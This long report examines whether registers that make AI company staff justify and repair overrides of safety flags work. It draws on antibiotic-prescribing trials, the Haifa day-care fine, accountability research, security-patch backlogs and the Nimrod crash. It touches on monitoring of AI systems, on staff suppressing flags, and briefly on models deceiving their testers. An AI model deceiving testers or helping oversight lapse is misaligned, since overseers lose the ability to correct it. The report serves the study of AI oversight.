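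Antibiotics do not help against flu or most cases of bronchitis, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. In a trial published in 2016, Meeker, Linder and colleagues recruited 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. They randomly assigned each practice to none, one or more of three interventions for 18 months. All the clinicians also received training on the prescribing guidelines.

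The intervention closest to an override debt, called accountable justification, prompted clinicians for a written reason as they entered a prescription. The reason went into the patient's record unless the clinician cancelled the prescription, according to USC Schaeffer Center's *Without a ‘Nudge;’ Old Prescribing Habits Die Hard*. A second group of clinicians got a monthly email telling them whether they were "a top performer", and a third saw a pop-up suggesting other treatments.

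The table combines the trial's main results with those of a follow-up that Linder and others published in 2017. The follow-up figures come from *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a report by the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP.

| Intervention | Extra fall in inappropriate prescribing, compared with controls | Rate when the intervention ended | Rate a year later |
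|---|---|---|---|
| Written justification | 7.0 percentage points | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Comparison with peers | 5.2 percentage points | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| Suggested alternatives | Not statistically significant | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| None (controls) | – | 14.2% | 11.8% |

Having to give a reason clearly reduced prescribing, but by less than some accounts suggest. The USC Schaeffer Center says justification reduced prescribing by 18 points compared with the control group, but that is the total fall, and prescribing in the control group also fell by about 11 points. An appraisal published by the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) gives the 7-point difference and cites the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know they are being observed. The training and a long-term decline in prescribing may also have contributed. If observation caused much of the fall, an AI company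 might get part of the benefit of a register just by telling staff that it counts overrides.

The AAFP also notes that the clinicians knew which intervention they were getting. This would be a serious flaw in a drug trial, but it matters less here because the intervention was to make people aware that they had to answer for something.

An earlier pilot by the same research group found no such effect. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7 to 5.2 per cent during the pilot year, but that none of the three interventions was significantly associated with the fall. The pilot was too small to be conclusive. According to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review that compares the two studies, the pilot's result was compatible with anything from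 a halving to a doubling of the odds of prescribing. The positive finding on written justification therefore rests mainly on one trial, by researchers who had designed the intervention.

### What happened when the prompts stopped

After the 18 months, the researchers stopped the interventions and tracked prescribing for another year, covering 7,489 visits. At the start of that year, the inappropriate prescribing rate among clinicians who had been writing justifications was 8.1 percentage points lower than among the controls. By the end, the gap had shrunk to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. Only the clinicians who had received the monthly emails were still doing significantly better than the controls.

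The researchers suggested that clinicians quickly noticed when a prompt disappeared, but a missing email was less obvious. The emails might also have made careful prescribing part of doctors' self-image. Debra Goff, a specialist in antibiotic use who was not involved in the study, told CIDRAP that physicians are competitive and that "public shaming works".

The effect of peer comparison also fades, at least in part. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* followed 29 practices where doctors had received a training session and feedback comparing them with their peers. Across 260,900 visits, the share that ended with an antibiotic fell from 35.2 to 23.0 per cent during the programme, then rose to 28.9 per cent in the 14 months after the feedback stopped, reversing almost half of the improvement. The study had no control group, so other changes could explain some of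 the fall or the rise.

The same weakness affects comparisons of how often nurses override locked medicine cabinets before and after a hospital starts reviewing the overrides. The hospital will often retrain its nurses at the same time, or change the list of drugs they may take out without a pharmacist's check, so the review might not be the cause of any drop in overrides. A hospital that starts reviewing after an unusually bad month would probably see some improvement anyway.

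An AI company should therefore expect a register to reduce careless overrides only while staff have to use it. If the company dropped the requirement during a busy release, overrides would probably start to rise again within the year.

### Whether the reasons are any good

The antibiotic trial measured what doctors prescribed, not the quality of their written reasons. The easiest way for a doctor to avoid writing a reason was to cancel the prescription, which was also what the guidelines recommended. The prompt could therefore work even if every reason that doctors did write was useless.

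In the Norwegian hospitals described earlier, staff who opened restricted records often gave reasons that were useless to an auditor. They had usually already decided to open the record, and no guideline prohibited it. An engineer facing an override form can avoid answering for the override in a worse way, by calling the alert false.

The wording of the override form can help a little. Staff can write "expected behaviour" about any alert. But to answer "What would you see if this alert were real, and did you look for it?", they have to discuss the specific case. On June 27, that question would have required OpenAI's on-call staff to explain why agents in a hacking test needed a shared message board. Their explanation might have been bad, but a reviewer would have had a specific claim to check.

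### The day-care fine

The best-known evidence that a penalty can backfire comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to wait with them. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded late pickups at ten centres for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began to charge 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. A babysitter would have charged about as much for half an hour. The fine ended after week 16. These averages come from the published data for each centre:

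| Late pickups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine at six centres) | Weeks 17–20 (no fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine doubled lateness, and lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is correct.

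One explanation is that the fine gave parents information. The contract had never specified what would happen to a parent who was often late, and some may have worried that the centre would eventually exclude their child. Once they saw a small fine, they concluded that the manager would do nothing worse, and they went on believing this after the fine was removed.

The other explanation is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they should not abuse. The fine made her time something they could buy, and people feel no guilt about buying as much of a service as they want.

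In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment and recorded each family's lateness. Late pickups rose again with the fine, and this time they rose significantly further after it ended. The increase was largest among families who were already often late.

By contrast, people who were given the day-care situation in an online survey said they would be late less often if there were a fine, and their answers returned to the starting level when the fine was removed. But the situation was hypothetical, so their answers may not match what parents do when they are held up at work.

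A real fine also worked in Asnières-sur-Seine, a French town of about 83,000 people. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pickups at the town's 32 after-school centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, the first year of the fine. The town had involved parents in designing it and told them about the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. There was no comparison group, and the scheme differed from Haifa's in several ways, so nobody can tell which difference mattered. The threat of exclusion fits the first Haifa explanation well, because French parents could not conclude that paying a few euros was the worst that could happen.

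Who receives the money can also matter. For *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (2019), Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup paid laboratory participants in advance to do a task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the pay and left a partner with extra work. Making them compensate the partner did not change how often people did the task on average, because people who cared about others did it less often while more selfish people did it more often. When the payment went to the experimenter instead, it no longer looked like a purchase from the partner, and the people who cared about others did the task more often.

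### When an override debt becomes a price

An override debt would work like the Haifa fine if an engineer knew in advance what repaying it involved, found that small compared with the benefit of going ahead, and had no further obligation afterward. For example, a ten-minute form is worth filling out to save a day of computing time. Before the company introduced the form, the engineer may have hesitated out of a vague sense that ignoring an alert was irresponsible and might lead to trouble. With the form, the engineer knows that the trouble amounts to ten minutes of paperwork.

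A company could make this worse by charging product teams for overrides, for instance by billing them for the safety team's review hours. The charge resembles the payments to the partner in the laboratory experiment, and a product manager with money left in the budget could reasonably think their team had bought the right to override.

A duty to explain an override differs from a fine because a reader can reject the explanation. If that reader can also stop the run, the engineer cannot know in advance whether the override will stand, and has to consider whether the reasons would convince somebody else. The duty to repair the fault also has to remain after a convincing explanation. Otherwise the explanation would settle the matter, just as paying the fine settled a parent's account for the day in Haifa.

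Heavy penalties can also reduce overrides. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large enough fine would reduce lateness, and stopping a system when its repair is overdue is a much heavier penalty for a company than filling in a form. But the penalty deters staff only if they believe the company will impose it. If managers extend the first three deadlines, everyone learns that an overdue repair requires only another signature.

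The antibiotic follow-up gives some reason to think that a duty to explain does less lasting damage than a fine. After the fine ended in Haifa, parents were late far more often than before it began. After the justification prompts ended, doctors' prescribing moved back towards the control group's level but did not exceed it. The doctors apparently had not come to see an unnecessary antibiotic as acceptable so long as they explained it. They were volunteers with professional standards, though, so staff with weaker standards might respond differently.

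### When accountability improves judgment

*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a review of 266 experiments, found that accountability has many good effects on how people decide and behave, though it warns that laboratory results do not always carry over to public organisations. But Philip Tetlock, who ran many of the early experiments, told Beck (2017) in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

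One of those experiments shows why the results vary so much. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on four disputed issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous, while others expected to defend them in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative or somebody whose views they did not know. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and half afterwards. The researchers scored each person on how many sides of an issue they had considered and how well they had connected them.

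People who knew the views of the person they had to answer to moved towards those views. Those who did not know them, and had not yet taken a position, thought in the most balanced way, because they had to anticipate objections from any direction. People who had already taken a position spent most of their effort defending it.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the wider research and identified the conditions under which accountability encourages self-critical thinking. The last column of the table shows how these conditions apply to an override.

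| Condition | Encourages careful thought | Encourages conformity or self-justification | For an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people learn they must answer | Before they form an opinion | After they have committed themselves | Ask for the reasons before the run continues |
| What they know of the audience's views | Nothing | They know what it wants to hear | Choose the reviewer after the entry is written |
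| The audience's competence | Well informed and interested in accuracy | Easy to satisfy with a plausible story | Use a reviewer who can read the logs |
| The audience's right to ask | People accept it | They resent it as interference | Use someone whom engineers respect |
| What they answer for | How they decided | How things turned out | Judge the decision on what staff knew then |

The first row suggests changing the register outlined earlier, which gives the engineer until the end of the shift to record an override. By then the run has been going for hours, and the engineer is defending a decision already made. The antibiotic prompt appeared while the doctor could still cancel the prescription. An engineer should likewise write at least two or three sentences of the entry before letting a run continue, even if the rest has to wait.

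The last row matters most after something has gone wrong. In *I couldn't have known*, Markman and Tetlock (2000) made some participants accountable for a stock investment that turned out badly for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Those participants were especially likely to deny responsibility on the grounds that they could not have known. They were right, but someone who ignored a clear warning can make the same defence. An entry written at the time helps to tell these cases apart by showing what the person knew.

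Accountability can also make people worse at admitting mistakes. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which participants put the most additional resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. An owner who has extended a repair deadline twice is in a similar position. Assigning the next review to somebody who approved neither extension would help.

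### Raising fewer flags

If each override creates work, staff can reduce that work by overriding less or by having fewer flags to override. For example, a tester can mention a worry in conversation instead of filing it, or an engineer can set a monitoring tool to ignore a type of event. Companies can also raise a limit in their safety policies, as described earlier, but the tester's and engineer's changes are harder for an outsider to notice.

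If testers stopped reporting doubtful cases, the override count would look better even if people treated warnings the same way. Suppose a team receives 100 flags a month and overrides 50. Without the doubtful cases, it might receive 60 and override 30. Overrides would fall by 40 per cent, but the team would still override half of its flags, and 40 possible dangers a month would go unrecorded.

There is little direct evidence that people do this. The antibiotic studies offer a partial test, because a doctor can escape criticism by changing the diagnosis, for example from bronchitis, which rarely justifies an antibiotic, to a sore throat, which sometimes does. *Improving antimicrobial prescribing for upper respiratory infections in the emergency department* looked for such relabelling after emergency doctors began to receive comparisons with their peers, and found no significant trend in the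 diagnoses concerned. However, according to the paper, this check covered the control hospitals, where doctors had no new reason to relabel anything. If that is correct, the check cannot rule out relabelling at the hospitals where doctors received the comparisons.

The earlier pilot is slightly more reassuring. The share of all respiratory visits ending with an antibiotic fell from 38.7 to 24.2 per cent, and it would have stayed about the same if doctors had merely moved patients from one diagnosis to another. But the pilot could not link the fall to its interventions, so it is weak evidence about what people do under pressure to justify themselves.

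The risk is probably greater for AI safety flags. A patient with a cough turns up whether or not the doctor wants to fill in a form, and the visit leaves a record, but a tester's feeling that a model is slightly off goes unrecorded unless the tester reports it. Testers who know that their manager wants to launch also resemble the participants who expected to talk to someone with known views and shifted their opinions without being asked.

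Several precautions would make suppression less likely or easier to detect. The debt should fall on the person who overrides a flag and the manager responsible for the repair, never on the person who raised it. Someone outside the team should control the monitoring tools' settings. The company could also plant a harmless imitation of a dangerous event every few weeks and see whether anyone reports it, much as Anthropic did when it inserted dangerous commands into its testers' approval requests. If staff report eight out of ten planted events one quarter and four out of ten the next, a fall in overrides over the same period is not good evidence of improvement.

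### From prescriptions to executive decisions

The antibiotic trial is most relevant to people who repeatedly make the same kind of decision, such as on-call engineers. A clinician in the follow-up year saw about 30 patients for whom an antibiotic was inappropriate, which is enough to form a habit and to calculate a rate. An engineer who handles alerts every week is in much the same situation. However, the researchers could use guidelines to decide which prescriptions were inappropriate, and an AI company usually has no such standard for overrides. Ranking engineers by how often they override would therefore penalise those who correctly dismiss bad alerts. A company could rank them by the share of their overrides that an independent reviewer found careless, but it would need enough reviewed cases for each engineer.

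Executives override safety flags much less often than doctors prescribe antibiotics, and each case is different. Three decisions a year are too few for a meaningful comparison with peers, and executives have no habit of overriding for a prompt to change. They also have more to lose, since delaying a model may send customers to a competitor, while a doctor who withholds an antibiotic risks disappointing one patient. None of the trials or experiments described here put people under that kind of pressure.

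Research on managers gives little reason to expect the same benefit. In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment at advertising agencies, managers made predictions using their own judgment and market research. Expecting to answer for the predictions changed how much weight they gave to each, but the change differed between departments. The managers seem to have moved towards whatever their colleagues would accept. At an AI company, colleagues on the business side may readily accept a competitor's upcoming model release as a reason to override a safety flag.

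When two employees emailed OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring, the executives gave the release schedule as their reason. A rule requiring a written justification would probably have produced the same answer. The executives might have acted differently if they had known beforehand that someone with the power to refuse them would read their justification.

Timing is a particular difficulty with chief executives. By the time a chief executive signs off on a release, the company may have announced a date and promised the model to customers. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about a release decision after it is made, and according to Tetlock, people at that point mostly defend what they have done. In exceptional cases, both bodies must approve the release in advance. That is closer to the conditions in which accountability improved people's thinking, although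 a chief executive usually has a good idea of what the board wants to hear.

Tetlock warned Beck that extrapolating from laboratory results to real politics is hard. Political leaders, he said, are skilled at managing how their decisions look, and they naturally dig in when stuck with a failing policy, as Lyndon Johnson did over Vietnam. Executives have much of the same skill, and often a communications department to help them. To limit executives' overrides, a company would do better to rely on someone who can withhold approval than on the discomfort of having to explain.

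## Whether recorded obligations are met

A register may lead people to override less often, but the remaining overrides stay dangerous unless somebody does the work it records. AI companies do not seem to publish figures on how often that work gets done, so the evidence comes from other records of unfinished work, mainly lists of security flaws, programmers' notes about their own shortcuts, and warnings that programmers have silenced. In most of these, a large share of the work is still undone after a year.

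### How a backlog grows

The backlog stays level only while a team repays debts as fast as it takes on new ones. With a level backlog, a company whose staff override 20 flags a month and take four months to repay each debt will have 20 × 4 = 80 debts outstanding.

If the team closes only 17 debts a month, the backlog keeps growing by three a month, from 80 to 152 after two years. The team's managers could still truthfully report 408 completed repairs in that time.

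In 2025, organisations fixed 63.7 million instances of known security flaws, about 30 per cent more than the year before, according to Security Point Break (2026), which summarises a yearly report by the telecoms company Verizon. But the number of instances rose by 78 per cent, from 296 million to 527 million. An AI company that doubles its test runs could fall behind in the same way unless it also adds people to do the repairs.

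### Deadlines for known security flaws

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of security flaws that attackers are already exploiting. In November 2021 it began setting deadlines for federal agencies to fix them. These should be some of the easiest obligations to meet, because the danger is proven and a patch usually exists.

CISA says the catalogue has significantly sped up repairs at federal agencies, according to SecurityWeek's *Faster Patching Pace Validates CISA’s KEV Catalog Initiative*. This is plausible, but CISA was judging its own programme, and agencies would probably hurry to fix a flaw under attack even without a deadline. A better test would compare federal agencies with similar organisations that had no deadline for the same flaws. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches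 Based on Risk* notes that the directive did not penalise those that missed their deadlines.

Most organisations outside the federal government have no duty to follow the catalogue. CyberScoop reports that Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found they had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the listed flaws, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The data cover November 2024 to October 2025, and the number of critical flaws needing a patch had risen by half, according to CPO Magazine. Organisations may therefore have fallen behind despite working just as hard.

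The median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43. Most flaws were still open and the median presumably leaves them out, so the typical listed flaw lasted longer. Even 43 days is slow compared with the attackers. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive, cites data showing that, of the flaws attackers had used at some point, they were using 42 per cent on the day the flaw became public and 75 per cent within 28 days.

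In June 2026, CISA issued a directive that tells agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer work on lower-risk ones (CISA, 2026). This approach is close to the middle view on overrides, and it suggests that CISA did not expect agencies to fix everything promptly.

### Repeat findings at the Department of Veterans Affairs

Federal agencies also keep plans of action for their other security weaknesses, and auditors check their security every year. *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG), made 19 recommendations, only two of them new, and closed six earlier ones, according to the office's summary. Some of the other 17 repeated findings from several previous years. If the auditors did not merge or split any recommendations, 23 were open before the audit, and the department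 had completed about a quarter of them.

The VA did not accept the recommendations. It argued that the audit did "not fully reflect the current state" of its security programme, MeriTalk reports. According to FedScoop, the department also says it cut the number of plans of action more than a year old by 93 per cent in fiscal 2025, the year the audit covers.

Both accounts could be right. A recommendation can concern a problem across many systems, while a plan of action may cover a single weakness, so the VA could have cleared hundreds of old plans without satisfying the auditors. But a department can also reduce the number of old plans by accepting the risks, or by closing the plans and opening new ones for the same weaknesses. The 93 per cent figure alone does not show which happened. An auditor would need to know why each plan was closed.

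### Shortcuts that programmers admit to

Programmers who take a shortcut often leave a comment beside the code, such as "TODO" or "FIXME". Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt. The comment is a basic register entry, usually with no owner, due date or consequence for leaving the shortcut unfixed. Because open-source projects publish every change to their code, researchers can see when each comment appeared and whether anyone removed it.

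Bavota and Russo (2016) studied 159 projects, and Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues followed five in *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compared projects built around large language models with older machine-learning projects and with ordinary software. Some figures for the first two studies come from *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021).

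| Study | Projects | Share of comments removed | How long they lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavota and Russo | 159 | About 57% | Over 1,000 code changes on average, when fixed |
| Maldonado and colleagues | 5 | 74.4% on average | Median of 18 to 172 days, depending on the project |
| Selvanayagam and colleagues: language-model software | 159 | 49.1% | Median of 553 days |
| Selvanayagam and colleagues: older machine learning | 159 | 53.9% | Median of 401 days |
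| Selvanayagam and colleagues: other software | 159 | 55.8% | Median of 776 days |

Programmers eventually remove between half and three quarters of these comments, even without a deadline. Part of the difference in lifetimes may come from the methods, because Selvanayagam and colleagues allowed for comments that were still there when the study ended. Their software for finding such comments was also unreliable. When they checked a sample of 377 from the language-model projects, 44 per cent were not admitted debts.

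The oldest debts were the least likely to be removed. In the language-model projects, programmers removed the first admitted debt in a file only 4.2 per cent of the time. Selvanayagam and colleagues think later code comes to depend on early shortcuts until the shortcuts are too hard to undo. Zabardast, Bennin and Gonzalez Huerta (2020), in *Further Investigation of the Survivability of Code Technical Debt Items*, similarly found that faults tend to stay much longer once they have passed a certain age. They studied 31 open-source systems and two industrial ones, and the industrial teams removed faults faster.

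About 11 per cent of the language-model debts that Selvanayagam and colleagues classified depended on another group updating its software. One comment, referring to a software library, read "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated". A deadline cannot speed up the other group's update, but it can prompt someone to check whether the update has arrived.

Who is responsible for the repair also matters. In the two earlier studies, most of the shortcuts that disappeared were removed by the programmers who had introduced them. *The Dangers of Non-Self-Fixed Architecture Technical Debt and Its Impact on Time-to-Fix* (2026) found that when the people who created one kind of design fault also fixed it, they repaired over 80 per cent within about 600 to 800 days. Faults left to others took 2,000 to 3,000 days to reach the same share. The difference was smaller for a second kind of fault, and people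 may keep the easier repairs for themselves. Still, this is a reason to keep the engineer who made an override involved after a manager takes over the debt.

Staffing probably matters too. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (2026) found that programmers removed a larger share of admitted debts in projects with less code per contributor. They removed debts less often in scientific software than in other open-source projects.

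An override debt would have a named owner, a deadline and a penalty, so people should be more likely to act on it than on a TODO comment. Many TODO comments also concern untidy code that a team can reasonably leave alone. But the timescale is worrying for AI, because a debt that lasts 553 days would remain outstanding through several generations of models.

### Warnings that programmers silence

Many programmers use tools that scan code for likely mistakes, and they can tell a tool to stop reporting a particular warning. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* that these suppressions generally accumulated in ten open-source projects. Programmers either removed them fairly soon or left them for years. In one project, suppressions from April 2015 were still there in August 2023.

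Of the 1,873 suppressions in the latest versions of the code, 952 no longer hid any warning. Sometimes a programmer had fixed the fault and forgotten to remove the suppression. A long list of suppressions can therefore exaggerate how much work is left. Leftover suppressions can also cause harm. Hu and colleagues found 59 suppressions that later hid at least 184 additional warnings, which the programmers may never have seen.

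Some suppressions are correct responses to false alarms. Hu and colleagues list false alarms among the common reasons for suppression. But Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) found in *Quieting the Static* that false alarms accounted for only a minor share of suppressions, and that many suppressions left a real problem in the code.

The evidence closest to AI monitoring comes from security teams. Their detection rules raise an alert when computer activity matches a pattern, and they add an exclusion when harmless activity keeps setting off a rule. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) traced nine years of changes to a large public collection of such rules. Maintainers had added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrawn them 304 times. The paper estimated that 86.7 per cent of exclusions were still in force after three years.

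Three quarters of the removals came within the first year. Dhananjeyan and U suggest this is because people usually review a rule when it has raised an alert, and an exclusion stops the alert that would have reminded them. Maintainers also did not appear to prioritize the dangerous cases. Exclusions lasted just as long when no other rule in the collection covered the same kind of attack, and 63 of 71 such exclusions were still in force.

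Earlier research on detection rules found that when maintainers reversed a change, they typically did so within 114.5 hours. That figure leaves out every change that nobody reversed, so someone who read it alone might wrongly think exclusions last less than five days. A company that reports its average repair time from closed debts alone would make the same mistake.

Only one researcher checked the study's automated classification by hand, and the public rules do not show what each security team changed on its own systems. Many of the exclusions may still be correct. Because nobody had promised to revisit them, the study shows what happens to overrides without due dates. An engineer who tells a monitoring tool to ignore network scans during hacking tests creates the same kind of exclusion, and an expiry date would serve as a reminder to revisit it.

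### The Nimrod's open hazards

Operations can also continue while a safety record is visibly unfinished. In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently written the aircraft's safety case, which was supposed to identify its hazards and show that they were under control.

Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, found that BAE Systems had presented its work on the Nimrod safety case as complete with about 40 per cent of the hazards still "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". The company did not make clear to the Ministry of Defence how many hazards remained. The ministry's project team signed off the work anyway, and later wrongly rated the hazard behind the 2006 fire as "tolerable". Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was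 safe because it had been in service for about thirty years.

An open hazard did not ground the Nimrod, so people could leave it open or close it on a poor judgment with little consequence for themselves. Haddon-Cave was investigating a fatal crash, so his findings do not show how often safety cases are this incomplete. But the ministry's rating resembles NASA's waivers, many of which went ten years without review, because people in both organisations settled entries by deciding that the danger was acceptable.

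### How a count can fall without repairs

Suppose an AI company has 80 open override debts. In one month, managers close 15 of them by accepting the risk, merge another 20 into four entries and extend the deadlines on the ten that are overdue. The register now shows 49 open debts and none overdue, although nobody has repaired anything.

In software, the number of warning suppressions can fall without anyone fixing the flagged code or trying to deceive. In one project that Hu and colleagues followed, it fell from 530 to 230 when developers deleted 199 files. In another, it fell from 290 to 105 after the team switched scanning tools.

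Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, went back to the five projects that Maldonado and colleagues had studied and examined what happened to the code when a comment disappeared. Adding up their results for the five projects gives these totals:

| What happened to the code | Comments removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers deleted the whole section of code | 736 | 44% |
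| Programmers left the code as it was | 176 | 10% |
| Programmers changed the code | 779 | 46% |

Zampetti and colleagues counted 3,727 admitted debts after cleaning up the data. Programmers had removed the comments for about 60 per cent of them. If the shares above are typical, fewer than three in ten admitted debts ended with a change to the code they described. Leaving the code alone was sometimes right, because a programmer had already fixed the problem elsewhere or decided that the shortcut was good enough. But only about 8 per cent of removals had a note that mentioned the debt, so a later reader usually could not tell whether either reason applied.

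An AI company can repay a debt by withdrawing a model, just as deleting faulty code removes the fault. But its next model may come from the same data and training methods and have the same problem, so the debt should pass to that model until a test shows that the problem is gone.

In ordinary software, programmers rarely add tests aimed at the debts they have admitted. *Is Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tested?* (Yoshimoto, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,175 removals of such debts in eight projects and found that programmers had added a test aimed at the debt in only 3.4 per cent of them. Existing tests already covered much of this kind of code, which may partly explain why programmers added so few.

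The following measures are harder to improve without doing the work, though managers could still distort each of them:

| Measure | What it reveals | How managers could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest debt, counted from the original flag | Entries that everyone has stopped looking at | Close it and open a new entry |
| Renewals per debt | Deadlines that nobody enforces | Set very long deadlines at the start |
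| Share closed by a verified change | How many closures involved a repair | Use an easy test |
| Share of each month's debts still open after 90 days | Slow repairs, including unfinished ones | Merge new debts into old entries |
| Hours of overdue work | Large repairs that count as one entry | Underestimate the work |

Norway's offshore safety regulator uses a measure like the last one. Oil companies report to it the hours of overdue maintenance on their equipment, and merging two entries does not reduce the total.

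A company should look at the age of its oldest debt and its verified closures together, because a manager under pressure to reduce the age may close the debt without a repair, as happened with the shuttle's O-ring problem. Verification has weaknesses too. Yoshimoto and colleagues found almost the same rate of new bugs within six months whether or not programmers had added tests. Over a longer period, the rate was slightly higher with tests, at 6.32 per cent against 4.37 per cent. Programmers may have written tests mainly for the most difficult code, and many of the tests did not concern the debt. A verified closure is still better evidence than an unexplained one, but only if the test could have exposed the original problem.

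### What AI companies have in place

Knowing how to fix a problem helps, but it does not guarantee that the problem gets fixed. Patches usually exist for the flaws in CISA's catalogue, yet the organisations in Verizon's data left about three quarters of them at least partly unfixed. AI companies often know how to repair ordinary software and equipment, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt its server, but they often do not know how to stop a model from deceiving its testers. They would probably leave debts of that kind open much longer.

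An outside enforcer seems to matter mainly if it can stop something. The VA's inspector general is independent and publishes its findings, but the department can disagree and carry on. An airline cannot ignore the FAA in the same way. The outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI are more like the inspector general, because they have no announced power to stop a system over an overdue repair.

None of the lists measured here had automatic expiry, so they cannot show how much expiry improves completion. Expiry does limit the danger when people fail to finish the work, as when a missed repair deadline grounds an aircraft. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works similarly for alerts that staff have not resolved. But no AI company has announced a rule that makes the permission expire after somebody overrides a flag.

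An AI company usually has one of the three features, a known repair, for faults in ordinary software, but it may have none for a flag about a model's behaviour. Automatic expiry is the only feature it could introduce without waiting for a regulator or a scientific advance.
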